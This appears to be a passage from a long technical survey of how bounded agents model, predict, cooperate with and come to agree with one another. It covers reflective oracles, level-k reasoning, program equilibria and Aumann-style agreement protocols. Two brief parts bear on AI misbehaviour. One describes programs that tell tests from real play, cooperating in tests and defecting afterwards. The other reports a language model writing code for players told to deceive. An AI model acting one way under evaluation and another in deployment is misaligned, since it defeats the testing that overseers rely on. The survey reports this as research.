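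The oracle can avoid the diagonal argument by randomizing its answers. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes 60 percent of the time, the program would output 1 only 40 percent of the time, so the right answer would always be no. But if the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the right answer would be yes. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

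In matching pennies, each program can ask the oracle whether the other is more likely to play heads or tails. By the same reasoning, the only consistent answers make both programs play heads half the time. Neither program has to simulate the other. A program can estimate its opponent's probabilities to within one in a million by asking 20 questions about different values of *p*, halving the range each time.

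Programs with such an oracle can carry out every computable strategy. They can also carry out best responses to beliefs about all the strategies such programs can carry out, so an agent with suitable beliefs has its grain of truth.

Agents that also have to learn the rules of the game may fail to do so if they maximize expected utility, because they may never try an action they wrongly believe to be disastrous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

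No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that one of these oracles is limit-computable, so a program can produce a series of answers that approach the correct ones. They compare this process to an anytime algorithm, but nobody can tell how close its current answer is, so it has no performance profile that an agent could use for metareasoning. Their construction searches through tables of approximate answers, using finer approximations as the number of questions grows. For ten questions there are about 10^30 possible tables.

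### Extensions in 2025

The 2016 proof covered agents that use Thompson sampling. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which agents know the game and always play a best response to their beliefs. In matching pennies, impatient agents of this kind eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

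Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires that for every randomizing strategy in the set, the set also contain a deterministic strategy that always picks a move the randomizing one might have picked. Some strategies that use the oracle have no such deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can vary continuously, but a computable game can't have arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the agents' beliefs so that two moves have exactly equal value.

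However, all the agents have to use the same oracle. In the matching game, "both choose A" and "both choose B" are each consistent, so one oracle could predict the first and another the second. Agents that relied on different oracles could fail to coordinate. A shared oracle therefore helps agents coordinate, much as a convention would. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify in general, and suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

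Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, model "embedded" agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Most theories instead treat an agent's choice as separate from the world it is trying to predict.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*. Using the payoffs from earlier:

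- expected payoff if it cooperates = 3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 5
- expected payoff if it defects = −3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 8*q*

Cooperating is better if *q* is above 0.625. Against an exact copy, *q* is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and −3 from defecting. Orthodox game theory still recommends defection, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

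Embedded agents with a grain of truth provably come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it. These beliefs can be wrong about actions nobody takes. For example, two agents that always cooperate never find out whether defecting would have led the other to defect.

Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth with a reflective oracle and a prior that covers every computable universe and gives more weight to simpler ones. A universe takes less information to describe if its agents resemble one another, so this prior leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and others. Both the oracle and the prior are far beyond what any real machine could compute. But Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealized model of AI systems built on foundation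 models, which are large general-purpose models that can predict both their own observations and their own actions.

### Thinking a fixed number of steps ahead

A practical program has to cut the regress short, most commonly by reasoning about others to a fixed depth. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2014) give an everyday example of reasoning that stops too soon. Parents have to teach children to look both ways before crossing a one-way street, which suggests that children naturally assume drivers will behave rationally.

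Level-k models use a number to describe how many steps a player takes in reasoning about the others. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and may choose at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

In the standard illustration, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33. A level-2 player picks about 22, a level-3 player 15 and a level-4 player 10. The numbers keep falling towards 0, which is the only equilibrium.

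But 0 is a good choice only if the others have reasoned nearly as far. Suppose you join one of two groups of nine players. In group A, eight players pick 33 and one picks 22. In group B, eight pick 22 and one picks 15. The table shows the target (two-thirds of the average, including your number) and whether you win.

| Your depth | Your number | Target in group A | Result in group A | Target in group B | Result in group B |
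|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 33 | 21.3 | Lose | 14.9 | Lose |
| Level 2 | 22 | 20.5 | Share the prize | 14.2 | Lose |
| Level 3 | 15 | 20.1 | Lose | 13.7 | Share the prize |
| Level 4 | 10 | 19.7 | Lose | 13.4 | Lose |
| Unlimited | 0 | 19.1 | Lose | 12.7 | Lose |

The best depth of reasoning is one step beyond that of most of the group. In group A, a level-3 player reasons more than a level-2 player and gets nothing for it. The extra reasoning hurts because it rests on a wrong assumption about how far the others have reasoned. An agent with correct beliefs about the others' depth could reason further without expecting to lose by it. In the guessing game with the digit of pi, by contrast, computing hurts an agent because the other agent knows about it and reacts.

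People usually stop after a few steps of reasoning. In experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, which put the target near 25, so a guess of 0 would have been far off.

In cognitive hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a player responds to a mix of all the levels below its own, weighted by how common it thinks each one is. If a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be level 0 and 60 percent to be level 1, it expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks about 27 instead of 22. Such players move towards 0 more slowly because they always expect some opponents not to have reasoned at all.

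In both kinds of model, each player assumes that everyone else reasons less deeply. When two level-2 players meet, each takes the other for a lower-level player, and both are wrong. Neither can correct the mistake by observation, because the opponents it considers don't include one like itself. Reasoning to a fixed depth therefore ends the regress, but leaves the players with beliefs that lack a grain of truth.

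### Models within models

Level-k reasoning was designed for simple games. In 2005, the computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended the idea to agents that plan over many steps with incomplete information. The standard model of such planning for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected long-term results. In their interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to the other agents' beliefs, goals and ways of choosing.

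A fireboss might be unsure whether its neighbour has a fire, and whether the neighbour thinks the fireboss has one. The neighbour's beliefs may include a model of the fireboss, which may include a model of the neighbour. To make the problem solvable, the designer limits how deeply these models are nested, and the models at the lowest level represent other agents as part of the environment.

The computation grows quickly with each level of nested models. If a fireboss considers ten possible models of its neighbour, and each contains ten models of the fireboss, there are already 100 combinations. A third level makes 1,000, and each may require solving a planning problem. The value of computing another level depends on whether the neighbour is likely to reason that deeply.

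### Predicting imperfect choices

Instead of limiting the number of levels, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, limit how precisely each agent optimizes. They give each robot a default way of behaving and restrict how far its plans can depart from it, as measured in bits of information. The probability that a robot follows a plan is then proportional to:

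default probability of the plan × e^(β × utility of the plan)

β is the robot's level of rationality. If β is 0, the robot follows its default behaviour, and as β grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best plan. If a robot has two routes that are equally likely by default, and one is better by 10 units of utility, it takes the better route 52 percent of the time when β is 0.01, 62 percent when β is 0.05, and 79 percent when β is 0.13.

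The robots predict one another by starting from a guess about everyone's behaviour and repeatedly updating each robot's plan in response to the others'. The plans usually settled within ten rounds. Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of six and eight drones that had to swap places with the drones opposite them, 6 metres away, without colliding. They varied one drone's β and kept the others' at 0.05. In the six-drone simulation, that drone climbed out of the others' way when its β was 0.01, but flew almost straight when it was 0.13, and the others moved aside.

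The method therefore lets a robot account for others' imperfections, but in the simulations every drone knew every other drone's β, which removes much of the prediction problem. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that methods for modelling opponents often need restrictive assumptions of this kind. Every drone also evaluated 500,000 sampled plans, so the drone with the highest β gained by choosing good plans more reliably, not by doing more computation.

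### Predicting behaviour without modelling minds

An agent can also avoid the regress by not modelling what others think. Iain Wallace and Michael Rovatsos did this in 2009 with the Expectation-Strategy-Behaviour (ESB) framework. An expectation specifies what the agent thinks will happen under certain conditions, how it can check this, and how it will revise its expectations depending on the result. The strategy limits how much the agent reasons about future revisions, and the behaviour part turns the agent's conclusions into actions.

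For example, a fireboss could expect a neighbour to lend a bulldozer whenever the neighbour has no fire, and test this by asking for one. If the neighbour refuses, the fireboss might expect further refusals until the neighbour next needs help. The fireboss never needs to know what the neighbour believes about it.

This reduces the computation needed for prediction but limits prediction to situations that the expectations cover. A fireboss that understood why its neighbour had refused might be able to predict the neighbour's response to a new offer, such as a promise to return the bulldozer within an hour. The diagonal argument still applies, because a neighbour that could work out the fireboss's expectations and gained by defeating them could do the opposite of what the fireboss expected.

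## How can an agent that lacks logical omniscience reason about agents like itself?

A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Assuming such omniscience is merely unrealistic for an agent on its own, but it becomes contradictory when the environment contains a description of the agent, as it does when others predict what the agent will do.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difference with two decisions. The first is a bet on a digit of pi too distant for any real agent to compute. Under standard theory, the agent should compute it anyway, which is useless advice but not inconsistent.

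In the second decision, a safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 if it chooses the risky one. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, doesn't randomize, and always takes the option that pays more:

1. The agent's choice follows from its code, so the agent already knows what it will choose.
2. If it will choose the safe option, the risky one pays 1, so it chooses the risky one.
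3. If it will choose the risky option, that option pays 0, so it chooses the safe one.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so no such agent can exist, however fast its computer. In a game, another player who predicts the agent can have the same effect as the copy of its program. A theory for agents that predict one another therefore cannot assume logical omniscience, even if computation is unlimited.

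### Putting prices on unproved statements

One replacement is logical induction, a theory of rational belief for agents that haven't worked out all the mathematics, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. A logical inductor works like a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical statements, and a share is worth 1 if its statement is true. The prices serve as probabilities. They are rational if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

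Suppose the inductor keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.3 for distant decimal digits of pi. A trader could sell one share for each digit and gain 0.2 per share on average. The price must therefore approach 0.1, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better than chance.

The market can also price statements about its own prices, such as "today's price for this statement is below 0.5". Traders profit by buying when the price is clearly below 0.5, because the statement is then true, and by selling when it is clearly above, so the price settles near 0.5. They can't exploit tiny differences because the theory requires their orders to change smoothly with the price.

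Turning these beliefs into choices is harder. An agent needs to know what reward each option would bring, but a bet on an option it never chooses is never settled. If the market wrongly prices an option as terrible, the agent avoids it and nothing corrects the price. Garrabrant pointed out this problem in 2017. Occasionally choosing at random would solve it, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomize.

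### Following the hypotheses that keep their promises

Their own theory, bounded inductive rationality, is about choice from the start. The agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward (a number from 0 to 1), and then sees the reward of that option only. It also has a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational relative to this set if it meets two conditions:

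- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

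Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between the safe and risky options. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 0.5, and another recommends the risky one and promises 1. The agent always estimates its reward at 0.5. It tests the risky option in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise chooses the safe one. In the first 1,000 rounds it makes ten tests, which all yield 0, so the second hypothesis falls 10 short of its promises. The agent's average reward is 0.495, which is 0.005 below its estimate. After a million rounds and 20 tests, the gap is only 0.00001, and both conditions hold in the long run.

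Any agent that meets the conditions must end up choosing the safe option almost always. The first hypothesis always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. The agent's average reward must then also be at least 0.5, and the risky option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. The contradiction doesn't arise because the theory makes no use of what the risky option would have yielded in rounds when the agent chose the safe one.

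Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but a small allowance eventually lets it bid again. The allowances shrink over time, so testing bad hypotheses reduces the agent's average reward less and less.

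The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses and, under mild conditions, provably can't manage with the same amount, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. This matters less than it would for agents that learn by Bayes' rule. Those agents need a grain of truth, meaning that their prior must give positive probability to their opponent's actual strategy. This agent only has to test advice and doesn't need a correct model of its opponent.

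The theory's main weakness is that both conditions concern the long run, so an agent that chooses badly for the first billion rounds can still satisfy them. Bounded optimality instead ranks programs by their results on a given machine, but the best program is usually hard to find.

### What can such agents converge to in a game?

When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each tries only to maximize its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting, meaning a result that shows a wide range of outcomes is possible. In the long run, each agent averages at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice. For any mix of outcomes that gives both agents more than that, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to it.

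In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself −3 by defecting. All of these long-run patterns are therefore possible, at least approximately:

| Pattern | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate in 1 percent of rounds and defect in the rest | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Agent 1 always cooperates; agent 2 defects in 70 percent of rounds | −2.6 | 4.4 |

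Many outcomes remain possible because a hypothesis's record depends on what the other agent does during the tests. Suppose both agents usually cooperate, and one of agent 1's hypotheses recommends defecting and promises a reward of 5. Agent 1 has to keep testing it, and the two conditions allow agent 2 to either defect or cooperate in the test rounds. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 each time instead of the promised 5, and can go on cooperating. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets the promised 5 and can't go on rejecting the hypothesis.

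A more selective hypothesis might promise 5 only in rounds when agent 2 will cooperate. Cooperation lasts only if the hypotheses can't reliably predict those rounds. The theorem shows that suitable pairs of agents exist, but not that two agents designed separately will cooperate.

Learning methods that minimize regret lead to mutual defection because they account for the higher payoff that defecting would have brought. The agents in the folk theorem, by contrast, use only the rewards they have received.

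### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without learning over many rounds. Two designers can each submit a program that receives the other program's code as input, unlike the programs in machine games. If neither designer could gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

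The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots score 3 each in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most −3, so neither designer gains by switching. But if one designer adds a comment to their copy of the code, the two programs defect against each other.

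A more flexible program would simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. Two such programs never finish, as in matching pennies, because each simulation starts another. Unlike in matching pennies, both predictions could be right, since "both cooperate" and "both defect" are each consistent with copying.

### Ending the simulation by chance

Caspar Oesterheld's solution is to let the program cooperate now and then without looking. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld (2022) describes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result. With ε = 0.1, a game between two copies might go like this:

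1. Program 1 doesn't cooperate outright, so it runs program 2.
2. The simulated program 2 doesn't cooperate outright either, so it runs program 1.
3. This simulated program 1 does cooperate outright.
4. The simulated program 2 copies it and cooperates, so the real program 1 cooperates as well.

The real program 2 goes through its own similar chain. Each chain contains ten runs on average, counting the first, and has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing more than 50. Every chain ends in cooperation, which each earlier program copies, so both programs cooperate with certainty, although each had only a 10 percent chance of doing so outright.

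An opponent that always defects against this program gets 5 with probability 0.1 and −3 with probability 0.9, an average of −2.2, whereas it would get 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, two copies of the program are in equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 0.75. Against the defector, the program scores −3.2, slightly worse than the −3 it would get by always defecting. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces this loss from 0.2 to 0.02 but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs.

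With three players, each program has two others to run. If ε is 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply and may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can reach any payoffs that the players could jointly achieve and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the outcomes possible in program equilibrium.

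### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about its opponent's code without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

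Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. They do so because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both programs cooperate.

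The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a statement S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P is true."

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then P", and it can also prove that S is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, it is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
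4. Since S is provable, P follows.

Much depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because the same argument lets them prove that they will both defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects similar surprising results and lists ten open problems.

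One of these problems was what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same limit on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

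FairBot cooperates with other versions of itself even if their designers used different programming languages. Oesterheld proves that it also cooperates with the ε-grounded version. However, FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

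| Program | Against a copy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot (no limit on proofs) | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues point out that no program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every opponent, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

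### Proofs of limited length

A computer can't run FairBot as defined above, because FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters, proves a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs, and shows that two of these FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. The result extends to programs with different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof that the other will cooperate.

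A larger limit helps because the length of the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The proof has to include the limit, k, but writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the proof takes 10,000 characters plus 100 for each doubling of k. With a limit of 10,000, the proof needs about 11,300 characters and doesn't fit. With a limit of 20,000, it needs about 11,400 and fits easily, and with a limit of a million it needs only about 12,000.

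Critch's theorem assumes that the proof system can check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker condition that is still sufficient for their system, and verified the whole argument with the proof checker Lean. They showed that a high enough limit exists but didn't calculate it, so a designer can't tell from the theorem whether a given limit is enough. Even a finite search could take far too long, and Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs do instead of running them.

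PrudentBot is harder to adapt. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy would find no proof that an unconditional defector will cooperate. Showing that no proof of up to k characters exists may take more than k characters. Whether two PrudentBots cooperate under such a limit therefore depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

### What if the code is only partly visible?

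Real agents can seldom verify what code the others are running. A company could publish one program and run another. Barasz and colleagues assume in their model that agents exchange code with perfect reliability, and they call this assumption artificial. Even if an agent has the right code, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation.

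Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a signal about which program they face. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing the signal, equilibria without randomization produce only the outcomes they produce in the ordinary game. Testing a program in advance has this weakness if the program can tell the tests from the real game, because it can cooperate in the tests and defect afterwards.

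Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play the prisoner's dilemma in a simulated population, where those that scored above average became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and they varied how sure a program had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it cooperated. When the signal reflected how the opponent behaves and programs had to be 80 percent sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be 50 percent sure needed a transparency of only 0.14, and those that had to be certain needed full transparency. These figures assume one answer to the open problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency,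 but there is no single threshold.

Full transparency doesn't remove the bad equilibria. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither responds to what it reads. With the eight programs fully visible, some equilibria guaranteed cooperation, others guaranteed defection, and one gave mutual cooperation 11 times in 18. Every simulated population reached full cooperation, but that fell to 97.5 percent of populations when the researchers added two more programs, so the result may depend on which programs are included. Reading code also doesn't determine which outcome to choose when there are several good ones. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot still face a bargaining or coordination problem in such games.

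### Language models as readers and writers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models read the code of 239 programs and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct, and still got 84 percent right when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Other models were much more accurate when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40 to 80 percent on the original code.

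Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and before the next stage each player could read its opponent's latest code and rewrite its own. Some players were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without exploiting others (the cooperative players), and some to use deception where it helped (the deceptive players). All three kinds generally scored highest against the cooperative players. When the researchers used the payoffs to simulate a changing population, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the payoff-maximizers took over the population.

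The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, as the players settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Another model judged that, after the first stage, only 9.9 percent of programs across both games showed no response to the opponent's previous program. Kimi K2 therefore responded to its opponents mainly by rewriting its programs between stages, not by writing programs that read code during play. Because retaliation can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game, the experiment doesn't test whether language models can cooperate in a single round, where only reading the other's code makes cooperation safe. Duclaux and colleagues' experiments do use single rounds, but with fixed programs instead of language models.

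## Should bounded agents trust and agree with one another?

An agent can learn from other agents as well as predict them. A neighbour's opinion may rest on evidence the agent hasn't seen or computation it hasn't had time to do. Accepting the opinion usually takes less effort than repeating the work, but the neighbour may be wrong.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners can't knowingly disagree. Suppose two agents start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule on different evidence. If it is common knowledge that agent 1 assigns probability p to a statement and agent 2 assigns it q, then p = q.

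The proof uses the set of all states of the world that are compatible with what is common knowledge. Agent 1 might have different evidence in different states, but it would give the statement probability p in each of them, so its average over the set is p. By the same reasoning, agent 2's average is q. Because the agents share a prior, the two averages are the same, so p equals q. The priors have to be identical, which is a much stronger condition than the grain of truth that agents need to learn to predict each other.

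### Reaching agreement without explaining anything

If two such agents disagree, they can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other only their current estimates. Suppose someone draws the 1 from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and the agents estimate the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4. Agent 1 knows only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent 2 knows only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9.

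1. Agent 1 knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so it says 1/3.
2. Agent 2 knows that the card is a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it says 1/2. This tells agent 1 nothing useful.
3. Agent 1 says 1/3 again. If the card had been a 4, agent 1 would now have worked that out and said 1, so agent 2 can rule out the 4.
4. Agent 2 says 1/3.

Agents can agree without combining their knowledge. Suppose two agents each see a different one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions when agents can reach agreement with a manageable amount of computation and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct.

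### How long does the conversation take?

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asks how many messages two agents with a common prior need before their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns stating their estimates, the answer is at most:

1 / (δε²)

The agents need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4. This bound doesn't depend on how much they know. Until they meet this standard, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε², where ε is the allowed gap between their estimates and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it (both 1/4 here). That average can't exceed 1, so the process has to stop.

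The messages can also be only two bits long. Each agent can say just whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imagined onlooker who shares the prior and hears the conversation but has no evidence of its own. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072. With N agents who talk only to their neighbours in a network, the number is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

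These agents behave very differently from people in an argument. Suppose agent 2 gives a prediction a 5 percent chance and agent 1 replies with 90 percent. Agent 1 should then expect agent 2's next estimate to be 90 percent on average, because agent 2 will treat the reply as a summary of everything agent 1 knows.

### Agents that can't calculate their own opinions

The bound on messages does not count the work of deciding what to say. Aaronson therefore also considers agents that can only calculate the quantity in question for any given state of the world and randomly sample the states that either agent would consider possible on its initial evidence.

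Before the conversation, each agent samples many states that fit its own evidence. For each of these, it samples many states that the other agent would then consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message. The samples form a tree, which the agent uses to interpret the messages it receives. The agents also add a little random noise to their messages, which hides small errors in their estimates. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the true state and read the whole conversation could barely distinguish them from perfect Bayesians.

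The amount of computation doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even to agree within 1/2 with probability 1/2, an agent needs a tree with up to 16 levels and more than 2^36864 draws and calculations, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expects better methods to reduce the computation, particularly for agents that can draw states compatible with the conversation so far, and concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. The result on messages supports this conclusion far better than the result on computation. Aaronson also leaves open how an agent can represent another's mind inside its own if both minds are the same size.

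### What a persistent disagreement must be about

Robin Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, studies agents that want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If these agents agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about something only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

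Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 puts the chance that a bridge will fail at 0.7 and agent 2 puts it at 0.4. Aumann's argument implies that two perfect Bayesians in their positions would have the same average estimate over all the states compatible with common knowledge, so the agents' average errors must differ by 0.3. Agent 1 would already have corrected any average error it had found in its own estimates, so it must think that agent 2's estimates are about 0.3 too low, while agent 2 must think that agent 1's are about 0.3 too high.

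An average error doesn't depend on whether the bridge will fail. Like a digit of pi, it is fixed but hard to compute, so neither agent can defend its position by citing private evidence about the bridge. Each has to believe that it reasons better than the other. Hanson's result shows what the agents disagree about but, as Aaronson points out, it doesn't give them a procedure for resolving the disagreement.

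People seem to distrust each other's reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree and knew that they disagreed. They discounted information that reached them through other people's actions, but not the same kind of information received directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of others' ability to make decisions.

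### Trust based on a track record

An agent can look at how often another has been right instead of arguing about who reasons better. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of a common prior with a condition on past accuracy. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns giving estimates for a new case each day until they agree, then learn the outcome.

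A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Collina and colleagues require this to hold separately for each estimate the other party has just given. For example, on the days when the doctor estimates 40 percent and the model then predicts 70 percent, the event must happen 70 percent of the time. The doctor must meet the same condition when responding to the model's estimates.

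Under this condition, disagreement makes the estimates more accurate. On the days in the example, the average squared error of the doctor's 0.4 is 0.30, and that of the model's 0.7 is 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two estimates. Every answer that differs from the last estimate by more than ε therefore reduces the error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero. Collina and colleagues prove three bounds, which hold on a share 1 − δ of days if the series of days is long enough:

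- The parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound.
- If they are estimating d quantities at once, they need at most d/(ε²δ) rounds.
- If they state only which action they would choose, they need at most 1/(εδ) rounds until each considers the other's choice within ε of the best.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first bound is 2,000 rounds and the third is 200. The final estimates are also more accurate on average than either party's initial estimates. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model meet the condition, so these agents don't need an enormous tree of samples.

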